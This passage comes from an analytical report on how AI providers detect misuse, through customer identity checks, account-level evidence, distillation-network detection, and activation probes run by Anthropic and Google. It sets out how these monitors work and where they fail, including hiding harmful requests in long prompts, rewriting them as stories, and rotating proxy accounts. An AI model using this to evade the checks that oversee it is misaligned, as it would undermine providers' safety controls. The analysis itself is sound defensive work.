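A provider can reduce the intrusion by limiting what reviewers see and when they see it. In the stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built, the reviewing model receives a score, a session identifier and shortened text for each excerpt. It can judge whether the excerpts form an attack without knowing who wrote them, unless the text identifies the writer. The provider could withhold account names until the review finds a pattern, and delete excerpts that never become part of one.

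The objection is weaker when all the sessions belong to one business customer under one contract, because that customer can hardly expect the provider to treat them as unrelated. The customer's end users can still expect their conversations to be treated separately, since they may not know which company's model they are using, let alone that the provider is comparing their conversations with those of strangers.

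## Identity checks for access to frontier models

Monitoring that adds up evidence by account works better when the provider knows who holds each account. Banks have long had to identify their customers, and in 2023 researchers proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power for AI. The US government does not appear to require such checks generally. AI companies have introduced their own checks, mainly for customers who want help with work the models would otherwise refuse.

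### Proposals to identify cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. The cloud company would check the customer's incorporation papers, directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the business or own at least a quarter of it. It would also ask what the computing was for and report high-risk customers to the government. The initial threshold would be about the computation used to train GPT-4, a level only a handful of models had reached at the time.

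Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could see a customer approaching the threshold without looking at its code or data. Confirming a customer's stated purpose would be harder, because training a model and running one can both take a lot of computing. Egan and Heim suggested checking what kind of chip cluster the customer had ordered and how its chips were connected.

They also expected evasion, because it had happened in banking. After US banks had to report transactions over $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller transactions, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several cloud companies, and antitrust law might limit what those companies could tell each other.

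The scheme did not cover the use of finished models. The consultant in Bamako, who built a national surveillance platform through one Claude subscription, would have stayed far below the threshold.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that was broader in some ways, with no computing threshold for identity checks, but applied only to foreign customers. Cloud companies would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity before opening an account. They would also have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and make sure their foreign resellers ran similar checks. A separate provision covered reports on training large AI models.

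ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the aim but argues that the rule would create privacy risks and make US cloud companies less competitive. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* describes a related worry, that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised the Commerce Department to proceed with only the identity checks for now and refine them with the cloud companies.

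The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy of the text from March 2025. Egan and Heim's scheme also seems to be only a proposal.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company cut off all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated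 export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A billing address does not establish nationality, but a provider that had checked every user's passport might have been able to keep serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

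### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI announced in April 2025 that organisations would have to verify their identity to use its latest models through the API. Forrester expected this to involve a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that the person belonged to the organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check applied to the organisation, not its individual users.

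OpenAI and Anthropic require extra checks for customers who want help with cybersecurity, because the steps for finding a flaw in a server are much the same whether the customer means to fix it or exploit it. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added further tiers. Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program.

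| Check | When it happens | What the customer supplies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Before using the latest models through the API | Probably a photo ID and proof of a link to the organisation | The latest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, for individuals | On application; approval can lapse if security settings change | Government ID, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals of security work from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
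| OpenAI Daybreak Red, for organisations | On application | Details of the organisation and its planned use | Fewer refusals from the flagship Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic identity verification | When a customer wants certain capabilities, or an account shows signs of abuse | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations add a business registration number | Those capabilities, or continued use of the account |
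| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | On application | Verified identity, a description of the work and a commitment to security controls | Security work that Claude would otherwise block, in three tiers |

OpenAI's physical security key holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists 1 September 2026 as the deadline for individual members to start using the key, but OpenAI's later help page lists 1 October. For its most restricted security model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI approves each organisation separately and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list. OpenAI can still block an approved customer's request, slow it down or send it to another model.

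Anthropic's three tiers apply to Mythos models from 5.1 onward and to Opus and Sonnet models from 5.5 onward. Businesses on its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, but independent researchers can get only Defense Access. The programme's terms in July 2026 required members to let Anthropic retain their data. A customer with zero data retention had to set up a separate workspace for work under the programme, and so gave Anthropic its identity and a log of that work in return for fewer refusals.

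Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If an account's behaviour suggests that it is operating from one of them or reselling access, Anthropic can require the holder to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they fail to do so.

### What a verified identity adds to a flag

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much identity can matter. Suppose a detector flags 80% of attackers and 10% of defenders, the people who test a system's security with its owner's permission. A flag is 8 times as likely for an attacker as for a defender, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of misuse by 8:

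odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (0.80 ÷ 0.10)

Suppose a flag is 8 times as likely for an attacker as for a defender. If there is 1 attacker for every 50 defenders among unverified customers who ask for this kind of help, a flagged customer has about a 14% chance of being an attacker (odds of 8 to 50). If there is 1 attacker for every 5,000 defenders among verified security firms, the chance is about 0.16% (odds of 8 to 5,000). The provider therefore has good reason to look at the unverified customer but little reason to look at the verified firm, even if both sent the same text and the model computed the same activations.

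A flag would have to multiply the odds by 800 to reach 14% for the verified firm from content alone. The detector would do this if it still caught 80% of attackers but flagged only 0.1% of defenders. A better probe or text classifier can increase the multiplier, but the starting odds have to come from another source.

Identity matters even more if the detector is weak. Some of the probes described earlier flagged around 40% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. At that rate, the multiplier falls from 8 to 2, and a flag on the unverified customer implies only about a 4% probability of misuse.

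Verification lowers the odds of misuse only if verified customers misuse the model less and keep control of their accounts. If thieves held 1 in every 500 verified accounts, theft alone would put the starting odds at about 1 to 500. The probability of misuse after a flag would then be about 1.6%, ten times the earlier figure. Providers therefore need to keep checking who is using an account after verifying its owner.

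### Illicit distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone uses it to covertly copy a model's abilities on an industrial scale without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that the copy may have the original's abilities without its safety measures.

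This is a good test of identity checks because most of the requests look harmless. A request to fix software reads the same whether a programmer will use the answer or a rival will train a model on it.

Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It says they used the answers to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. That averages fewer than 900 exchanges a day per account, which a programmer running several coding agents might also produce. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes an earlier letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two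 periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

The operators used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned this pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Spreading exchanges across many accounts is similar to structuring in banking, where people split a large sum into smaller transactions to avoid reporting requirements.

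Anthropic describes its methods only in general terms. It looks for irregular activity in account metadata to find networks of proxy accounts, then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them all together. It has also built classifiers to detect extraction attempts. In Alibaba's case, the text of the requests also provided evidence, because every request in the main pipeline carried a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning inside tags before answering. Thousands of unrelated customers are unlikely to use the same prompt of this kind, even though a single customer might have a good reason to use one. Anthropic does not say which of these signals came first, or whether any of the classifiers reads activations.

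Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the same for September. The Chinese newspaper Global Times also got no reply from Alibaba in June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, another company that Anthropic later accused. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology.

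China's commerce ministry has flatly denied that Chinese companies distilled US models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, though it was responding to accusations against Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot. US agencies side with Anthropic. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named Alibaba and five other companies in an advisory on 8 September. Just Security points out that it is hard to measure from outside how much any of these companies gained.

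Checking identities at sign-up would have made the campaign more expensive. The operators would have needed thousands of convincing documents and people willing to take a selfie, instead of 5,000 disposable email addresses. They might have turned to stolen API keys, which Anthropic says proxy services already use, or to companies with real registration papers. Anthropic says another Chinese lab, MiniMax, ran its own proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection.

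An account holder's identity may reveal little about the person using the model. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One of these users, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user thought the request was going to Kimi. Anthropic learned about the surveillance from the text of the request, since an identity check on the account would at best have led it to a proxy service.

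### Resellers, stolen keys and genuine agencies

A reseller can pass every identity check and then sell access to people who would fail them. The proposed US cloud rule would have required foreign resellers to identify their own customers, but a proxy service that exists to get around restrictions has no reason to do so honestly. Checking beneficial owners could expose some shell companies, although Egan and Heim note that US financial regulators have struggled with shell companies too. Account behaviour can also reveal resellers, because an account that serves dozens of strangers tends to be used differently from one that serves a single office. In Anthropic's approach, that difference can lead to an identity check even if the account looked fine when it was opened.

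Someone who steals a verified customer's credentials can get past even the most careful identity check. OpenAI's physical keys protect a customer who signs in through a browser, but an API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use it. The list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber makes this harder because a thief would also have to send requests from the customer's network, though an intruder who has broken into that network could still do so. A provider can reduce the damage by watching for sudden changes in what the account does, but this will sometimes interrupt a customer who has just started a new project.

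An identity check can confirm that a state intelligence service is genuine, but not that it will respect the rights of the people it watches. Spyware vendors' vetting has the same limitation. Knowing that a customer is a security service might lower the odds that it is a criminal gang but raise the odds that it will use the model for unlawful surveillance. A provider that gave every verified customer the same low starting odds of misuse would be most lenient towards some of the customers best able to cause harm.

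Supporters of identity checks can reply that a provider that knows an agency's name can still look up its record and legal powers, write limits into the contract and compare the agency's use with its stated purpose. Egan and Heim proposed a similar comparison for cloud customers. The comparison is more useful against an agency that exceeds its stated purpose than against one whose stated purpose is itself abusive.

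### Lost access and privacy

Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some lack an accepted document, some live in a country where the programme is unavailable, and others have good reasons not to give their name. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, photocopies or temporary paper documents. OpenAI admits that it removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of a technical error in its verification process. It asked them to apply again but did not guarantee approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

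Defenders of identity checks usually reply that people who fail them can still use the ordinary service. OpenAI says this of customers in regions without Daybreak, and a student who only wants to understand a security flaw may need nothing more. Without verification, the provider would have to apply the same safeguards to everyone, so hospital security teams would get as many refusals as anonymous strangers. This reply is much weaker when the check applies to the whole account, as it does when Anthropic suspects that someone is using Claude from an unsupported country. A dissident in Iran who uses a VPN may resemble the security officers the restriction is also meant to keep out.

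Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. When Anthropic announced its checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would keep their documents and use them for other purposes. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor, Persona Identities, holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic can view them when needed, such as for an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems or train models on them. It will disclose the data where legally required. Storing the documents separately from users' conversations limits what a thief could steal from one company, but a government could make a valid legal demand for both.

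Identity checks could also protect some privacy. In the invented example, a provider that knows a customer is a genuine security firm can ignore most flags on the firm's conversations, so its staff need to read fewer of those conversations. The firm gains this privacy only if the provider uses the lower odds of misuse to limit its reviews. If the provider collects the passport and keeps the log but reads just as much, it only learns more about the customer.

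## Probes on model activations in use at Anthropic and Google

Even after an identity check has changed the odds of misuse, a detector has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and use little enough compute to run on every request. In January 2026 Anthropic and Google each published a design for a detector that reads a model's activations while the model serves customers. Anthropic's is meant to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Google's is meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

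### The study that made probes look practical

In early 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, text classifiers that block harmful prompts and answers. It trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of each exchange.

Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much of this computation Anthropic could avoid by using probes and other detectors that need little compute (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 other harmful prompts. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had written about 2,500 of these test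 prompts to get past other classifiers.

The simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt, and it did worse than the smallest text classifier in the study. A dangerous sentence in a long prompt barely moved the average. The researchers got much better results by scoring each token separately and keeping a moving average of the scores:

new average = 0.5 × this token's score + 0.5 × previous average

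The prompt's final score was the highest value the moving average reached. The moving-average probe added almost no computation and did about as well as a text classifier that needed between 2% and 9% of the guarded model's computation. Retraining only the model's last layer to act as a classifier worked better, performing nearly as well as a separate classifier that needed 25% of the model's computation.

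The researchers also used the cheap detectors as the first stage of a cascade, with an expensive classifier behind them. The cascade's cost is

total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two

where f is the share of harmless prompts that stage one passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the guarded model and passes 5% of prompts to a classifier as large as that model, the total is 5.1%. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as stage one, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as running the expensive classifier on everything, and was nearly as accurate.

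However, the red-teamers had never attacked these probes, so the study could not show how well the probes would resist someone trying to beat them. Cunningham and colleagues warned that a cascade might make attacks easier, because a prompt that gets past the low-compute stage never reaches the high-compute one.

### How Anthropic's probe scores an exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* developed this approach into a system for live traffic, which red-teamers attacked directly. The researchers started from two weaknesses in the older text classifiers. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. The older system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, so the answer classifier could not use the prompt to interpret the code. The new classifiers read each answer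 together with its prompt.

These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The difference between the two reduced scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find other methods that made the answers less inaccurate.

The probe estimates, at each token t, the probability that the exchange is harmful:

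p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t contains the activations at token t from every layer of the model, joined into one list. W contains a trained weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 3 becomes about 95%.

The probe that used every layer missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, and probes that used fewer layers missed more. Using every layer still takes little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

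A single odd token can produce a high logit by accident, and a system that stops an answer at the first alarm can't afford many accidents. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) ÷ 16

Suppose 15 tokens in a window have a logit of −2 and one stray token has a logit of 10. The average is −1.25, well below 0, the logit for an even chance. Sixteen consecutive tokens with a logit of 3 would average 3, so sustained harmful content still scores high. Much shorter and much longer windows both miss more attacks. On live traffic, the probe uses a moving average instead of the window so that the server has to store only one number between tokens.

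### Why the training loss favours some tokens

Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same paragraph about a disease outbreak. In one, the user then asks how to make the pathogen more dangerous, and in the other, the user asks how hospitals should prepare. Ordinary training penalises the probe equally at every token for scores that differ from the label. Since the opening paragraph is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, the probe would learn to score it at 50%, although nothing in it is harmful.

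The researchers avoided this by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. They gave more weight to the tokens that the probe already scored highest:

loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄_s ÷ τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The denominator of w_t sums over all scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. A lower τ concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, and Anthropic set τ to 1.

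If three tokens have smoothed logits of −4, −3 and 2, they get about 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, the low scores on the first two tokens add almost nothing to the penalty, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless until harmful content appears. When the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the penalty comes from the third token, which the probe confidently misjudged. This suits a live system, where a single false alarm blocks the rest of the answer. Removing either the weighting or the smoothing let more attacks through, and removing both let through the most.

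The probe's training labels came from a text classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Sonnet 4, although labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. Either way, the probe was trained to predict a judgement about the text of an exchange rather than to recognise a purpose that the text left out.

### Combining the probe with a text classifier

In the full system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

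final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × text classifier's logit

The text classifier can override the probe only if the classifier is fairly confident. For example, if the probe's logit is 3, the text classifier's must be below about −3.7 to bring the final score under zero.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic to see what it would flag. The probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The paper does not report how many of these flags were correct, but since serious misuse is rare, most were probably mistakes.

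Combining the two detectors helps because they tend to make different mistakes, so each has a better chance of stopping an attack that the other misses. When the researchers had several detectors rank the same jailbreak attempts by how harmful they looked, the Haiku classifier's ranking was closer to a smaller text classifier's than to the probe's. On recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer through than either did alone. They also let fewer through than the two text classifiers together, which used more compute. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

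That independence could arise without any hidden knowledge. The probe uses the activations of a large model, Claude Sonnet 4, while both text classifiers are smaller models trained in similar ways. The probe and the classifiers could therefore interpret the same text differently.

The paper compares four systems that Anthropic built and attacked in turn:

| System | Computation, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
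|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the system with the probe uses about an eighth as much computation as the cascade of two text classifiers, and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier that reads every exchange.

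The probe refuses 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic compares with the 0.38% it reported for the original classifiers in 2025. That is a large drop, but the two systems that came just before the probe refused less traffic than it does. In a separate test, the probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did, so a university laboratory might notice the difference more than most customers would.

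### What the red-teaming established

Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

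This is a strong result for the whole system, but weaker evidence that the probe made it more secure than its predecessors. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, red-teamers would find at most one about 12% of the time by chance. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, they would do so almost half the time. Anthropic also changed the questions, rewards and guarded models between campaigns. A safer conclusion is that the probe saved a great deal of computation with no obvious loss of security.

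Bounty hunters may not be the most capable attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let attacks through even when the classifier worked correctly.

The campaign also showed that an account's refusal rate can be a useful signal. Anthropic counted attempts only from participants whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. An account with that refusal rate would stand out clearly on live traffic, where the system refuses one exchange in 2,000.

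### Why Google's probes look for a maximum

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cover prompts and earlier turns of the conversation, but the study did not test them on the model's answers. Google's main difficulty was the length of prompts, which can reach about a million tokens, enough for several large code projects. An attacker can put a short harmful request anywhere in a prompt that long.

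The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long and each token scores 4. The average is 4, and the probe flags the request. If the attacker adds 99,950 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average falls to about −1, and the probe misses the request. In Google's tests, an averaging probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. A probe that learned to give some tokens more weight than others still missed 88%, because even small weights on harmless tokens add up over a million tokens.

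Google's researchers replaced the average with a maximum, in a design they call MultiMax:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is a processed version of the activations at token j. Each v_h is a separate set of trained weights, so different sets can respond to different signs of an attack. The probe takes each set's highest score anywhere in the prompt and sums these maximums. Adding harmless code after the request can't lower any of them.

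A longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of causing at least one. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack in Google's tests but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The probe that Google selected for most of its experiments takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average in the prompt. A stray high-scoring token has less effect because it is averaged with its neighbours, but a harmful sentence still scores high because it fills several windows. Anthropic smooths scores over 16 tokens for the same reason. Google's probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

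When Google's researchers trained a probe on long prompts instead, the results were similar, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations for a million tokens would not fit in the processors' memory. They also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. Both designs they kept from that search used something like MultiMax.

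### How the probes compared with Gemini itself

For comparison, the researchers asked Gemini models to read the same prompts and judge whether they were harmful. The table's weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real traffic is harmless.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
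|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Simple averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

Flash and Pro were slightly more accurate than the selected probe overall, but the margins of error are wide enough to call the three comparable. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The moving-average probe, the type that did well in Anthropic's 2025 study, caught most attacks here but raised far too many false alarms, flagging 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. This suggests that a design that works for biological weapons may not suit a subject where harmful and harmless requests look similar.

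Of these tests, the multi-turn attacks most resemble an operator who reveals a project gradually. Each attack began innocently and became openly malicious over several turns of a single conversation. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, and Flash missed about one in seven.

Google also tested a cascade that classifies a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. The cascade sends the prompt to a Gemini model only when the score falls between the two. With Gemini Flash as that model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is too large to be due to chance.

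Google's cascade flags a prompt on the probe's score alone if that score is very high, while Anthropic's always uses a text classifier's output as well before refusing anything.

### Attacks that adapt to the detector

Google produced the rewritten attacks in the table by having Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each harmful request into part of a story, then checked that the model's answers were still harmful. One attempt per request got 42.5% of them past the selected probe, and a more elaborate method that revised its attempts did not do much better. The probe missed only 2.4% of jailbreaks that were already public. The paper concludes that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and cites other research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

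Google's result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts because the two companies measured different things. Google counted every harmful prompt that the detector missed. Anthropic counted only methods that produced detailed answers to most of its eight questions, so an attack that worked on one or two would not appear in the total. Anthropic's system also checked the answers, which gave it another chance to catch a disguised request. Harmful requests are also harder to tell apart from legitimate ones in programming, because programmers often ask for code that resembles an attacker's, while few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed weapons instructions.

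Surveillance is more like the problem Google faces than the one Anthropic faces. An agency building a database of dissidents can rephrase or do without the few tasks that a detector blocks, so it does not need one method that reliably extracts forbidden knowledge.

Google says its findings informed the misuse probes it now runs on the public version of Gemini. Unlike Anthropic, it has not published how often its probes flag live traffic, so outsiders can judge them only by the test results.

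### Later systems

Anthropic has since extended its probes to cyber misuse. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitored three categories of cyber activity while Anthropic restricted the model to vetted partners. SC Media reported a two-stage design like the one above for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. The first stage screens activations, and a classifier makes the final decision on whatever the first stage flags.

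At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, instead of refusing them, according to The Hacker News (2026). An honest customer still gets an answer and knows why it may be worse. But an attacker also learns immediately whether a new wording has worked, and an operator with an automated pipeline could try thousands. CyberScoop reported that in one test, Opus 4.8 reproduced nearly 80% of known software flaws without safeguards and 1% with them. Anthropic did not specify those safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from reading activations.

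When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after the US export order, it published what the cyber classifiers should block. It also explained that it sets the threshold to leave a "safety margin", blocking some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A provider can adjust the margin without retraining, so it could use the same classifier with a stricter threshold for a new customer than for a verified security firm.

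The newer cyber probe from Reflection AI, described earlier, addresses the labelling problem more directly. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into passages and label each passage. They compared probes trained on these labels with probes of the same kind trained on one label per conversation, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one matched pair, the passage labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90. The whole-conversation labels were slightly better for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95. A provider that wants to stop an answer at the right moment should therefore pay for passage labels, but one that only wants to know which accounts to investigate may not need them.

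Their results also show why tests on synthetic data can make a probe look better than it is. At the setting meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, the probe flagged 2.5% of the synthetic ones and 6.9% of those from real use. It flagged only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on Reflection's model, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, it missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, even though the attackers had received no feedback from the probe that might have helped them avoid it.

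Companies also use probes to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer of a system that monitors the company's internal traffic. The higher layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders. The system is meant to catch AI agents acting without authorisation, which is a different problem from catching a customer whose agents follow instructions.

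### The missing probe for surveillance

None of these systems is designed to detect surveillance. Alfano and colleagues list seven representative probes from different research groups, including their own, and none is specifically for detecting surveillance or profiling of people. A company could be using such a probe without having published it.

Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 cover some forms of surveillance. Spyware and stalkerware count as malware, which the cyber classifiers should always block. Abuse of the interception systems that phone networks maintain for the police counts as high-risk. Using public sources to identify people counts as low-risk, so Anthropic expects to allow many such requests, and web scraping falls outside the cyber classifiers. The Iranian browser extension disguised as a prayer times app would probably qualify as spyware. Voice-matching software like Lakana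 360's might not fit any category.

The shared-paragraph problem would be harder to solve when training a surveillance probe. In Anthropic's example of an exchange that starts harmlessly, the right label becomes clear from later tokens, but in the phone records case the lawyer's and the contractor's text is identical throughout. If half the training examples with that text are harmful, no weighting of the tokens can train the probe to separate them from the harmless ones.

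Probes that recognise only the subject matter, like those suggested earlier for call records and biometric registers, would be more realistic. The conversations of operators Anthropic banned are unusually good training material, but they come from a handful of countries. A probe trained on them might learn to detect Persian or the vocabulary of Chinese officials instead of surveillance. To prevent that, the harmless training examples would have to include plenty of ordinary government and telecoms work in the same languages.

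## Whether activations and written reasoning reveal more than the text

Anthropic and Google have shown that a provider can run probes on live traffic with little computation, but this does not show that activations reveal more about an operator than the text does. Information theory implies that an ideal reader of the text would learn nothing more from the activations, because the model computes them from that text. Real detectors are not ideal readers, so experiments are needed to determine whether activations help them in practice.

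### Why activations cannot contain more than the text

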